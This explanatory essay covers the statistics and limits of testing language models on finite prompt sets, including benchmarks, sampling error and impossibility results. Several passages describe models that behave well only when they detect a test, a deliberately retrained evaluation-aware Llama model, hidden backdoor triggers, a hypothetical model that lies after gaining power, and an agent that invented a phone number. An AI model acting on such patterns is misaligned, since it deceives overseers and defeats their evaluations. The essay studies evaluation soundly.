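# Testing language models on a finite set of prompts: what benchmark results show about the prompts nobody tried

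## What a benchmark score is and why some call it anecdotal

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. The text goes in and comes out as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, any attached documents and the earlier turns of the conversation. Changing a single comma in any of these makes a different prompt. The set of all prompts a model could receive is its input space.

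Nobody can test a model on every possible input, so testers use a small number of them. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks (the items) with a rule for scoring the answers. The US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), says benchmarks are common and suit organizations short of time, expertise or money, but cannot serve every purpose. Companies also advertise their scores. In December 2023, Google's chief executive announced that a version of Gemini had "a score of 90.0%" on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024). Some critics think such a score is closer to an anecdote than to a measurement.

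### From one item to a published average

Koh's *Current LLM Evaluations Do Not Sufficiently Measure All We Need* describes a small test from 2024. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The testers vary the two numbers. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also her brother's sister.

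Testers give the model an item like this through a harness, which is the software, instructions, tools and settings they use to run a model on a benchmark. One such piece of software, the LM Evaluation Harness, supports more than 60 academic benchmarks, according to NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type*. For the Alice puzzle, a harness might fill in the numbers, add an instruction to put the final answer on the last line, and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. It then sends the prompt to the model and stores the reply. A scoring rule compares the number on the last line with 3 and gives a mark of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A model that reasons correctly but writes "three" may get 0 if the rule accepts only digits, so the mark depends on the harness as well as the model.

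Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no answer key, so testers often use a second language model as the judge. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, warns that the grader matters as much as the test, and reports that some of these judges have rated repetitive, wordy answers too highly.

The same prompt can also draw different replies each time it is run. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends several trials per item. It notes that replies vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider's computers batch requests. Testers who run several trials must decide how to combine the results. Suppose five trials on the Alice puzzle come out right, wrong, right, right, wrong. The average is 0.6, but a majority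 vote gives 1, as does pass@5, which counts an item as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell which method was used, and NAAIMES asks testers to say which.

The last step is an average over the items. If the benchmark has n items and the model's mark on each is s₁, s₂ and so on, then

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

On the Alice puzzle, the best model of 2024, GPT-4o, scored 65%. Yet it and the other leading models at the time scored at least 85% on both MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. Koh takes this gap as a reason to doubt that MMLU and HellaSwag measure reasoning. At the least, a reader's opinion of GPT-4o would depend heavily on which score they had seen.

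An average score also hides how consistently a model answers the same question. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other of logical arguments to classify as valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent when asked the same question again, and most of the variation was between questions. On the logic task, their answers to the same question varied more. That difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model that answers a question correctly today will do so again tomorrow.

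### What makes evidence anecdotal

In 2024 Google's Gemini told a user "Please die," and the exchange spread because it was shocking. It was real, but it is an anecdote, meaning a case that someone reports because they noticed it or liked it, with no known rule of selection. Readers did not learn how many conversations had contained nothing like it, or how many similar ones had gone unreported. Flattering anecdotes, such as a demonstration video of an attempt that worked, have the same defect, because viewers don't know how many attempts came before it.

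By this definition, benchmarks seem to solve the problem of anecdotal evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes asking a model a few science questions and forming an impression as "anecdotal", and calls a benchmark dataset the more robust method. Koh draws a similar contrast, arguing that engineers can trace an error in ordinary software to a particular part of the code but can't do so with a language model, whose output is also partly random. General statements about a language model therefore have to rest on repeated testing at scale.

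This argument has some merit. Once testers have fixed a benchmark, every item counts, so a tester who follows the rules cannot leave the Alice puzzle out of the average after seeing the wrong answer.

The critics, though, are worried about how people wrote or collected the items and how they picked this benchmark over others. The Markup reported that benchmark items often came from amateur websites. NAAIMES concedes that testers who want a machine to do the grading will favor questions a machine can grade. If no known rule decided which questions were included, even a complete and honest tally of the answers has no known relation to how the model would do on the questions left out. This is why these critics consider a benchmark score anecdotal, even when it averages a thousand items.

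### The objection in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The input space is effectively unbounded. Users can type anything, and instructions, documents and earlier turns multiply the combinations.
2. Any test suite that people can afford to run touches a vanishing share of that space.
3. People choose the items, and no chance procedure gives the other prompts a known probability of selection.
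4. Nobody can read a model's behaviour on untested prompts off its behaviour on tested ones.
5. So the score is a fact about the test and not about the model.

Few people dispute that the number of possible prompts is very large. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan bases a case against safety testing on this, because any evidence must come from a tiny subset of the situations a model could meet. Few people defend the way benchmark items are chosen, either. The Decoder reports on a review of 445 benchmark papers that found weaknesses in almost all of them, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks broken but fixable.

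The argument depends mostly on step 4, which has a mild reading and a strong one. On the mild reading, no set of tested prompts guarantees what the model will do on a new one. This is true, as it is of tests for medicines, bridges and drivers, but tests can provide good evidence without giving certainty. On the strong reading, tested prompts are no evidence at all about untested ones. A model that has solved the Alice puzzle with three brothers and two sisters would then be no more likely than any other model to solve it with four brothers and one sister. Step 5 would follow from the strong reading, but that reading is a claim about how language models behave, and the number of possible prompts does not establish it.

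How much the difference matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the test.

### Can, how often, never

Take an airline that uses a language model to answer customers on its website. Its managers might want to make any of these claims:

- The assistant can rebook a passenger after a cancellation.
- The assistant gives the correct baggage allowance in 97 out of 100 conversations about baggage.
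- The assistant never promises a refund that the airline does not owe.

A single success is enough to show that a system can do a task. If the assistant has rebooked a passenger, then it can, regardless of how many other prompts exist or who picked this one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats such a success as a lower bound, meaning conclusive evidence that the system can do at least this much.

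Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, ran a test of this form with a sample of one. They told an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Humans stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or an infrastructure fault and once because the agent had lost track of its login credentials. The team argues that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance.

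An anecdote is enough to show that a model can do something, provided someone has checked it and luck cannot explain it. A single correct answer to a four-option question shows very little, because a blind guess is right one time in four. An agent can't get a working app through Apple's review by guessing, but one success doesn't show how often it would succeed again. Kapoor and colleagues say that when the chance of success is low, a single success may show that a task is feasible but reveal little about a typical attempt.

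The baggage claim is about a rate, so one conversation can't support it. It needs a sample and a target population, which is the set of prompts the claim is about and how often each occurs. Here, the target population is everything customers ask about baggage. NIST distinguishes two rates that a benchmark score might represent. Benchmark accuracy is the expected share of correct answers on exactly the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is the expected share across the wider population of similar items.

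The objection hardly affects benchmark accuracy, which describes only how the model did on those items. It does affect generalized accuracy, more because of how the items were chosen than because of how many prompts are possible. If the airline's testers wrote all their questions about cabin bags while customers mostly ask about skis and pushchairs, the true rate could be far from 97%, and more questions about cabin bags would not reveal the difference. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a model that answers 60% of a standardized set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on other questions from the same set. Applying that figure to real security work also requires assuming that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the real ones.

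According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, so they describe a model that scores high on a set of mathematics problems as having mathematical reasoning ability.

The objection applies fully to the refund claim. "Never" covers every prompt in the input space, so only a check of every case or a proof could establish it. Even a perfectly drawn sample would leave nearly all the cases unexamined. The objection needs only the mild reading of step 4. A single counterexample, however, can refute a "never" claim. In the App Store run, Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent made one up without asking anybody. This refutes the claim that the agent never invents data, but it doesn't show how often the agent does so.

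"The model cannot do X" is also a claim about every possible prompt, and failures on a benchmark are weak support for it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it ran into a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests, neither of which has much to do with the ability being tested. Similarly, when a red team, a group of testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour, finds nothing after a long and competent search, the behaviour becomes less likely but is not ruled out. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, responds to such results with Carl Sagan's line that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which goes too far if taken literally. In 2025, tests by several AI companies could not rule out that new models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with stronger safeguards, according to AAP's *2026 International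 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

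## How many prompts there are and what no finite test can prove

A language model's vocabulary (the list of tokens it can read) and context window (the largest number of tokens it can take in at once) determine the size of its input space. Both vary between models, but a model might have, in round figures, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a context window of one million.

A prompt of 20 tokens, roughly a sentence of 15 English words, has 20 positions with 200,000 options for each. That makes

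200,000^20 = 2^20 × 10^100 ≈ 10^106

different prompts. For prompts that fill the context window, the number is 200,000^1,000,000, or about 10^5,300,000, and printing it in full would take roughly 2,000 pages. In Scientific American, Marcus Arvan compares language models with chess, for which he puts the number of possible moves at between 10^111 and 10^123. Prompts of 24 tokens already outnumber the higher figure.

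Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, such as a Korean syllable followed by a bracket and half a German word. A fairer count includes only text that somebody might write. Suppose ten tokens could plausibly come next at each position. Then there are 10^20 sensible prompts of 20 tokens, and a tester who ran a million every second would need 10^14 seconds, or more than three million years. With ten times as many computers, the tester could cover prompts only one token longer in the same time.

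The number of possible prompts is finite because a model's vocabulary and context window are both limited, so Arvan's description of it as "uncountably large" is imprecise. There are still too many prompts to test them all, but the distinction matters because some of the theorems discussed below hold only for infinite input spaces.

Most sensible prompts will never reach a model, either. If a billion people each sent 100 prompts a day for ten years, they would send about 3.7 × 10^14 prompts, fewer than one for every 270,000 sensible 20-token prompts.

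### How programmers test what they cannot try in full

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) described the same problem in a machine at his university, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There were 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but the circuit had to be right for all of them because nobody knew in advance which ones users would need.

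Dijkstra concluded from this that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that this is not quite true. A tester can try every input to a function that accepts only a few, and even when the inputs are unlimited, a passing test proves that the program works on the tested input. A test of a language model often doesn't prove even that, because the same prompt can produce a different reply another time.

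Dijkstra's solution was to examine the circuit's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he explained that someone who studies a mechanism this way can become convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Software testers use a related method called equivalence partitioning. They group inputs that the program treats alike and test a few from each group.

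Suppose the airline has an ordinary program that sets baggage fees. Bags up to 23 kg are free, bags up to 32 kg cost $100, and the program rejects anything heavier. A tester who reads the code finds two comparisons, which divide the weights into three groups. Tests at 10, 28 and 40 kg cover the groups, and tests at exactly 23 and 32 kg check whether the programmer confused "less than" with "at most". These five tests are enough for every possible weight, because the code treats all weights within a group the same way.

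The airline's language model has no such lines to read. The software that runs it applies the same kinds of arithmetic to every prompt, and the output depends on billions of numbers set in training. Researchers have worked out parts of what those numbers do, but the results don't give testers a usable partition. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, seemingly arbitrarily. The model might therefore use one procedure for a question about a 28 kg bag in English and another when the question is in French or follows a complaint about a late flight.

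A ReLU network, a common simple type of neural network, divides its inputs into regions and follows a single linear formula within each one. But Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that the number of regions grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network, so nobody could list them all for a large model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* expresses doubt that researchers, after more than a decade of trying, will get much further by tracing a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits.

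Without a partition, testers also struggle to tell which tests are redundant. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024) looked at five popular open-source testing tools and found that none could prioritize tests or skip redundant ones.

In practice, testers group prompts by what they mean to a human reader and hope that the model treats them alike. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues checked this for harmful requests in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026). They took 97 requests from a safety benchmark, made 1,836 variants of them, and gave both originals and variants to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both models refused more than 95% of the originals. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a variant. People reviewed these cases and confirmed only 19. In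 one, Claude Opus 4.8 had declined to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another when the researchers changed the wording and the target.

Grouping by meaning therefore worked most of the time, but was not guaranteed to work. The team could check nine claims about refusals this way, all taken from the companies' own safety documents, and the 19 cases contradicted six of them. The researchers found no counterexample to the other three, but did not treat them as verified.

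### Rules that agree on every test

Arvan's argument would hold even if testers could run far more prompts. He made it in the journal *AI & Society* and then in *Scientific American* on January 27, 2025. It concerns alignment, meaning that an AI system acts according to human intentions or values.

Suppose a model has passed every test of honesty. It may have learned to tell humans the truth, or it may have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Before that date, both rules produce the same answers on every possible test, so no amount of testing can distinguish them. The date has passed without a takeover, which eliminates the second rule, but the same rule with a date in 2027 fits everything observed so far.

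The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented this kind of puzzle in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

Arvan adds that some situations cannot be tested safely. No model has ever had power over humanity, for instance, so researchers can only simulate that situation and hope the results apply to the real one. He concludes that safety tests create an illusion of success, and that people will have to control AI the way they control each other, through policing, deterrence and social pressure.

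His journal paper goes further. Because misaligned rules that fit the evidence vastly outnumber aligned ones, it concludes that misalignment is always much more probable than alignment. This doesn't follow. For two rules A and B, probability theory gives

odds of A over B after the tests = odds before the tests × P(results if A) / P(results if B).

Arvan is right that the tests leave the odds unchanged if both rules predict the same results, because the last fraction then equals 1. But the odds before the tests may be very uneven. For example, the rule that switches to lying in 2027 might start with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the one for 2028 with 1 in 2,000, and so on, halving each year. Together, these infinitely many rules would have a probability of 1 in 500. Estimating how likely misalignment is therefore requires knowing how likely each rule was to begin with, which counting the rules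 does not provide.

### Gravity, simplicity and training

A common reply to Arvan is that his reasoning would rule out learning anything from experience. For example, every apple that has ever fallen is consistent with a law of gravity that stops holding in 2030. Physicists ignore that law because a simpler one, with no end date, explains the same observations.

People on Arvan's side answer that simplicity is a worse guide to trained networks than to nature. Training adjusts a network's numbers until its outputs score well, which can produce complicated behaviour that nobody intended. Their opponents point out that training tends to favour simple functions, so a rule with an arbitrary date is unlikely to appear unless something in the training rewards it.

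An experiment with a video game gives some support to each side. Researchers trained an AI agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run right, and when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, it ran past it. In training, running right and getting the coin had earned the same rewards. But when the researchers put the coin elsewhere in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. Countless bizarre rules would also have fitted those levels.

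Training seems to have avoided the bizarre rules, but it did not reliably produce the intended rule when two simple ones were possible. Testers should therefore worry less about rules with secret dates than about simple rules that their tests happen not to distinguish from the intended one, such as "behave well when the prompt looks like a test". A model could follow that rule because its output can depend on anything in its prompt, including signs that the prompt is part of a test.

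### The impossibility results of 2026

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem about this last worry. It has three assumptions: testers see only a finite set of interactions, models can respond to signs that they are being tested, and two possible models behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can tell the two models apart. The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility.

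Santos-Grueiro retrained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that such a model can exist. The retrained model complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary training methods were enough to produce this difference, but the experiment does not show how often it arises by accident.

The same paper gives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. If the model receives I nats of information about whether it is in a test, the probability of any given behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). When half of all cases are tests and the model always receives enough information to tell which, I is about 0.69. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, and if nothing distinguishes tests from use, it is zero.

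Agarwal considers procedures that take a model and return "aligned" or "unaligned". Such a procedure is sound if it never passes a misaligned model, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the model's size, such as the square or the cube. Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three properties, for two separate reasons.

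One obstacle to proving that a property holds on every input is the amount of computation required. For ReLU networks, the problem is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no method that is fast in all cases. For systems that can carry out any computation given unlimited memory, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can always give the right answer, however long it runs. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a chatbot will ever promise a refund that the airline doesn't owe. Somebody could give it a chatbot that first runs another program and makes the promise if and only if that program finishes. The tool's answer would then reveal whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can work that out for every program.

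Agarwal notes that this second result does not apply to deployed language models, because their context windows and numerical precision are limited. The obstacle for these models is NP-hardness.

The other reason is a lack of information. A tractable procedure can run only a limited number of tests. Agarwal assumes that, for any finite set of tests, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that respond identically to all of them. A sound procedure must reject the misaligned system, and therefore the aligned one too, so it isn't complete.

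Agarwal's own example shows how much depends on that assumption. A system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so the threshold must be 0.05 or lower. Nine evenly spaced tests from 0.1 to 0.9 can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. A single test at 0.05 can, and it shows whether the system is aligned for every threshold except 0.05 itself. Agarwal gets a guaranteed error only by letting an adversary choose the dividing line after the tester has chosen the tests. A tester who knows that the system is a threshold rule needs very little testing, just as Dijkstra needed fewer multiplications once he could look inside the circuit, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a language model.

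Testers who give up one of the three properties can have the other two. If they give up tractability, they can use exact solvers to verify small networks completely, though the time needed can grow exponentially. If they give up completeness, they can use a tool that certifies part of the input space and reaches no verdict on the rest. Agarwal tried this on a toy network with two inputs and 129 learned numbers, and the tool could certify up to 49% of the target region but reached no verdict on larger areas. If they give up strict soundness, they can test a sample and accept a small, stated chance of passing a bad model. Agarwal puts benchmarks and red-teaming in this last group, although their scores usually come without a reliable figure for that chance.

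Verification has limits even when the number of prompts is finite. Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to avoid the theorems about infinity by restricting AI to finite systems that always halt. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that an algorithm could in principle check one fixed system of this kind, but shows that the check can require a prohibitive amount of computation, and that no algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems. The second limit matters for an AI that rewrites itself, since nobody knows in advance which system it will become. An airline testing one fixed version of a model faces only the first limit, but it still can't check all 10^5,300,000 possible prompts one by one.

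All of these theorems describe the worst case. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees but stresses that the results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. The airline, for example, could have ordinary code check each refund against the booking before paying it. Programmers could verify that code even though they couldn't verify the model. This would protect the airline's money better than its reputation, because the model might still write a false promise to a customer.

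### What is left for claims about rates

The impossibility results show that testing alone cannot prove that a model never fails. They do not rule out claims about how often a model answers correctly, such as the airline's 97 correct baggage answers out of 100.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out when tests cannot support even a claim about rates. Suppose that some prompts, the triggers, make a model fail more often. They are a share ε of the test prompts and a larger share δ of the prompts in real use. Let L be the difference in failure rate between triggers and other prompts, and m the number of tests. For any method of estimating the failure rate in use, there is a case where the average error is at least

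(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the airline's assistant gets either every question about skis wrong or none of them, so L is 1. Skis come up in one of every 10,000 test questions but in 20% of customers' questions. With 1,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that none mentions skis. In that case, an assistant that always fails on skis gets the same test results as one that never does, although their failure rates in use differ by 20 percentage points. The formula gives an error of at least 4.5 points.

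If the airline instead drew its test questions at random from real conversations, each would have a 20% chance of being about skis, because 20% of real conversations are. The chance that none of 1,000 questions was about skis would be 0.8^1000, which is less than 1 in 10^96. This chance doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies when good results on some requirements carry over to others. It extends a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to be probably right within a small margin. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the observed requirements relate to the unobserved ones, as well as on the number of tests.

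Even questions drawn from real conversations can miss a deliberately planted trigger. Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person with a secret key could set off unsafe behaviour that no efficient tester without the key could detect. A failure rate measured on last month's conversations would not include that behaviour if nobody had used the key yet.

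## Random samples, chosen tests and the error that more items do not remove

A random sample of real conversations may miss a planted trigger, but it measures ordinary success rates well no matter how many prompts it leaves out.

Suppose customers sent the airline's assistant a million questions last year. Testers pick 500 of them by lottery, and the assistant answers 400 correctly, or 80%. Another lottery would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the share of correct answers over all million questions. If p is that share and n is the number of items, the standard error is

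√(p(1 − p)/n).

Testers don't know p, so they use the sample's score of 0.8 in its place, which gives a standard error of 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of random samples produce a score within 1.96 standard errors of p, so the testers can report 80% with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.5 points.

This formula assumes an infinite population. For a population of N prompts, statisticians multiply it by the finite-population factor,

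√((N − n)/(N − 1)).

If N is 500, the testers have tried every prompt, so the factor is 0 and no sampling error remains. If N is 1,000, the factor is 0.71 and the interval shrinks to ±2.5 points. For a million prompts, the factor is 0.9998. For 10^106, the number of possible 20-token prompts, it has 103 nines after the decimal point before any other digit. The interval is ±3.5 points in both of these last cases, and it can't get wider than that however large the population is, because the factor never exceeds 1.

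Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares this to tasting soup. One spoonful of well-stirred soup is enough, whatever the size of the pot. Likewise, a test can estimate the rate accurately from a tiny share of the input space, as long as its items are drawn at random. But halving the interval takes four times as many items, so the airline would need 2,000 questions for ±1.8 points and 50,000 for ±0.35.

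### The error of a sample that nobody drew at random

Most benchmark items don't come from a lottery. Meng gives an identity for the error of any sample, however somebody collected it:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

The error is the sample's average minus the population's average. The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between whether a prompt is in the sample and whether the model answers it correctly. It is positive if the prompts that the model can answer were more likely to get into the test. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcomes, which is √(p(1 − p)) when every answer is either right or wrong.

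A model answers six of ten prompts correctly. A tester picks five of the ten, and the model gets four of those right, so the score is 80% when the true figure is 60%. Here ρ is 0.41, the middle term is 1 and σ is 0.49. Their product, 0.20, is the 20-point error. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the tester picked the prompts.

In a random sample ρ is rarely exactly zero, but the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1). Substituting that value into the identity gives the standard error multiplied by the finite-population factor. Random selection keeps the correlation tiny, and it shrinks as the population grows. Other selection methods do not guarantee a small correlation.

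Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that intention, meaning that Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to show up in the data. Meng then imagined having answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, with the same correlation. If the vote is evenly split, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people.

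The usual formula would give this researcher an interval of ±0.06 points, but the true share would lie about 76 standard errors from the estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

### Why the correlation cannot stay fixed

The middle term of the identity grows with N, but the correlation must be tiny when N is very large, so this growth doesn't show that the number of possible prompts matters. For example, if a test has 500 items out of 10^106 prompts, with σ at 0.4, a correlation of 0.005 would give an error of about 9 × 10^48. This is impossible, because the error in a share can't be more than 1.

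No such test can exist, because when 500 prompts are in the test and almost all others are not, being in the test can hardly correlate with anything. Meng shows that the correlation is at most √(n/(N − n)), here about 2 × 10^−52, if the model answers half of all prompts correctly and the test covers less than half of them. As N grows, the correlation has to shrink along with 1/√N, so N cancels out of the error. Meng's warning that errors grow with the population applies when the sample remains a fixed share of it, such as 1% of voters.

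For a test that covers almost none of its population, the identity reduces to something simpler. Imagine that the testers went on choosing items forever in the way they chose the first 500. The average score on this endless test is the average over the test's distribution. The error that remains, however many items they add, is

average over the test's distribution − average over the target population.

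Neither n nor N appears in it.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, use the same identity to argue that image test sets can't establish how often a vision system will be right in the world. In one calculation they set the correlation at 0.1 and find that an error below 5 points requires testing half of all possible images, or 5 × 10^19 out of 10^20. But the correlation can't stay at 0.1 when a test covers a tiny share of those images. For a test of a billion images, it can't exceed about 0.000003 if the system is right half the time. A much smaller test could be within 5 points of the truth if its images were about as difficult as those the system would face in the world.

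Their other calculation is sound. They put the largest possible correlation into the identity and find that the error can reach about 50 points, a limit that doesn't fall as the test grows until it covers half the population. This is the worst case, not the usual error, but it means that size alone doesn't rule out a large error. The error can't be measured from the test results either. As Meng points out, everything in a sample was selected, so the sample contains no direct information about how selection relates to the outcome.

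### The airline's test with its shares reversed

Suppose 70% of what customers send the assistant is routine, such as questions about cabin bags, and the assistant gets 95% of it right. The other 30% is hard, such as a missed connection on two airlines, and the assistant gets half of it right. Its true accuracy in use is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%.

The testers find hard questions more interesting and reverse the shares, so the expected score is

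0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%.

With 500 items, the 95% interval is 63.5% ± 4.2 points. With 50,000 items, it is ± 0.4 points. The larger test costs a hundred times as much to run and its estimate is still 18 points too low, but readers will trust it more because its interval is narrower.

The identity gives the same 18 points for a population of any size, because the correlation shrinks as fast as the middle term grows:

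| Prompts in the population | Correlation ρ | √((N − n)/n) for 500 items | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.11 | 4.4 | −18 points |
| 1 million | −0.010 | 45 | −18 points |
| 10^106 | −1.0 × 10^−52 | 4.5 × 10^51 | −18 points |

The same test can also rank the worse model first. Suppose a rival answers 88% of routine questions and 62% of hard ones correctly. In use it would be right 80.2% of the time, slightly less often than the airline's assistant, but it would score 69.8% on the test to the assistant's 63.5%.

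A test can include many hard questions and still be useful, because testers who know the real shares can correct the score without adding questions. They score the routine and hard questions separately and weight the results 70 to 30, which brings the score back to 81.5%. Statisticians call this post-stratification. With 150 routine and 350 hard questions, the corrected score would have an interval of ±2.9 points, compared with ±3.4 for a random sample of 500. The interval is slightly narrower because the known shares fix the weight of the hard questions, while a random sample may happen to contain too many or too few of them.

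The correction requires knowing what share of the customers' questions falls in each group, and it only corrects for differences between groups. If the testers' hard questions are harder than the customers' hard questions, the weighted score is still too low. Goldman and Tsotsos make this point about images, and they think it would be daunting to list every feature that affects whether an image ends up in a dataset. Drawing the test items from a record of real use avoids the need for such a list.

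### The population behind a published error bar

An error bar on a benchmark score also needs a population, and usually there is no record of one to draw from. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at the AI company Anthropic, assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a super-population, an infinite and unseen collection of possible questions. The score then estimates the model's average over that collection, and the ordinary standard error applies. At a score of 80%, the 95% interval is ±6.1 points for HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, and ±1.1 points for MATH, which has 5,000.

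People wrote or gathered the test questions rather than drawing them at random from a super-population. The super-population is whatever collection would make their choices look like a random draw. For the airline's reversed test, 70% of the questions in that collection are hard. An interval of 63.5% ± 4.2 points is correct for that collection but misleading about the questions customers ask.

The assumption is still useful because even if the items were perfectly representative, the score would be uncertain by at least this much. A two-point lead on 164 questions is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. Miller also shows how to make comparisons more precise. If two models answer the same questions, testers can take the difference on each question and compute the standard error of those differences. A selection of unusually hard questions lowers both scores, so much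 of its effect cancels out. If the two models' scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, this method halves the variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Testers don't need to assume a super-population of questions if they claim only benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on the questions in the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy needs a different error bar from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the super-population.

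Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the benchmark and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on each question. In a simple case, the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance of a single mark, and inconsistency contributes 1/6. Asking each question K times divides only the 1/6 by K. For a benchmark of 500 questions, the 95% intervals come out as follows:

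| Trials per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | ±1.1 points | ±2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.5 points |

Repeated trials can settle how well the model does on these 500 questions. They can't make up for having only 500.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) compares the two measures using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its model beat a rival's on those questions without having good evidence that its model would also do better on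 another set of the same kind.

The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. NIST finds that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The agency also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields but which few AI testers use. Such a model estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, and treats the questions as random draws from a wider population. It produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

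Chemistry questions were estimated to be particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for these models, so people who pick items by how difficult they look may get a different test from the one they intended.

None of these calculations can establish whether a company's own questions are similar enough to the benchmark's for generalized accuracy to apply to them.

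### A precedent in psychology

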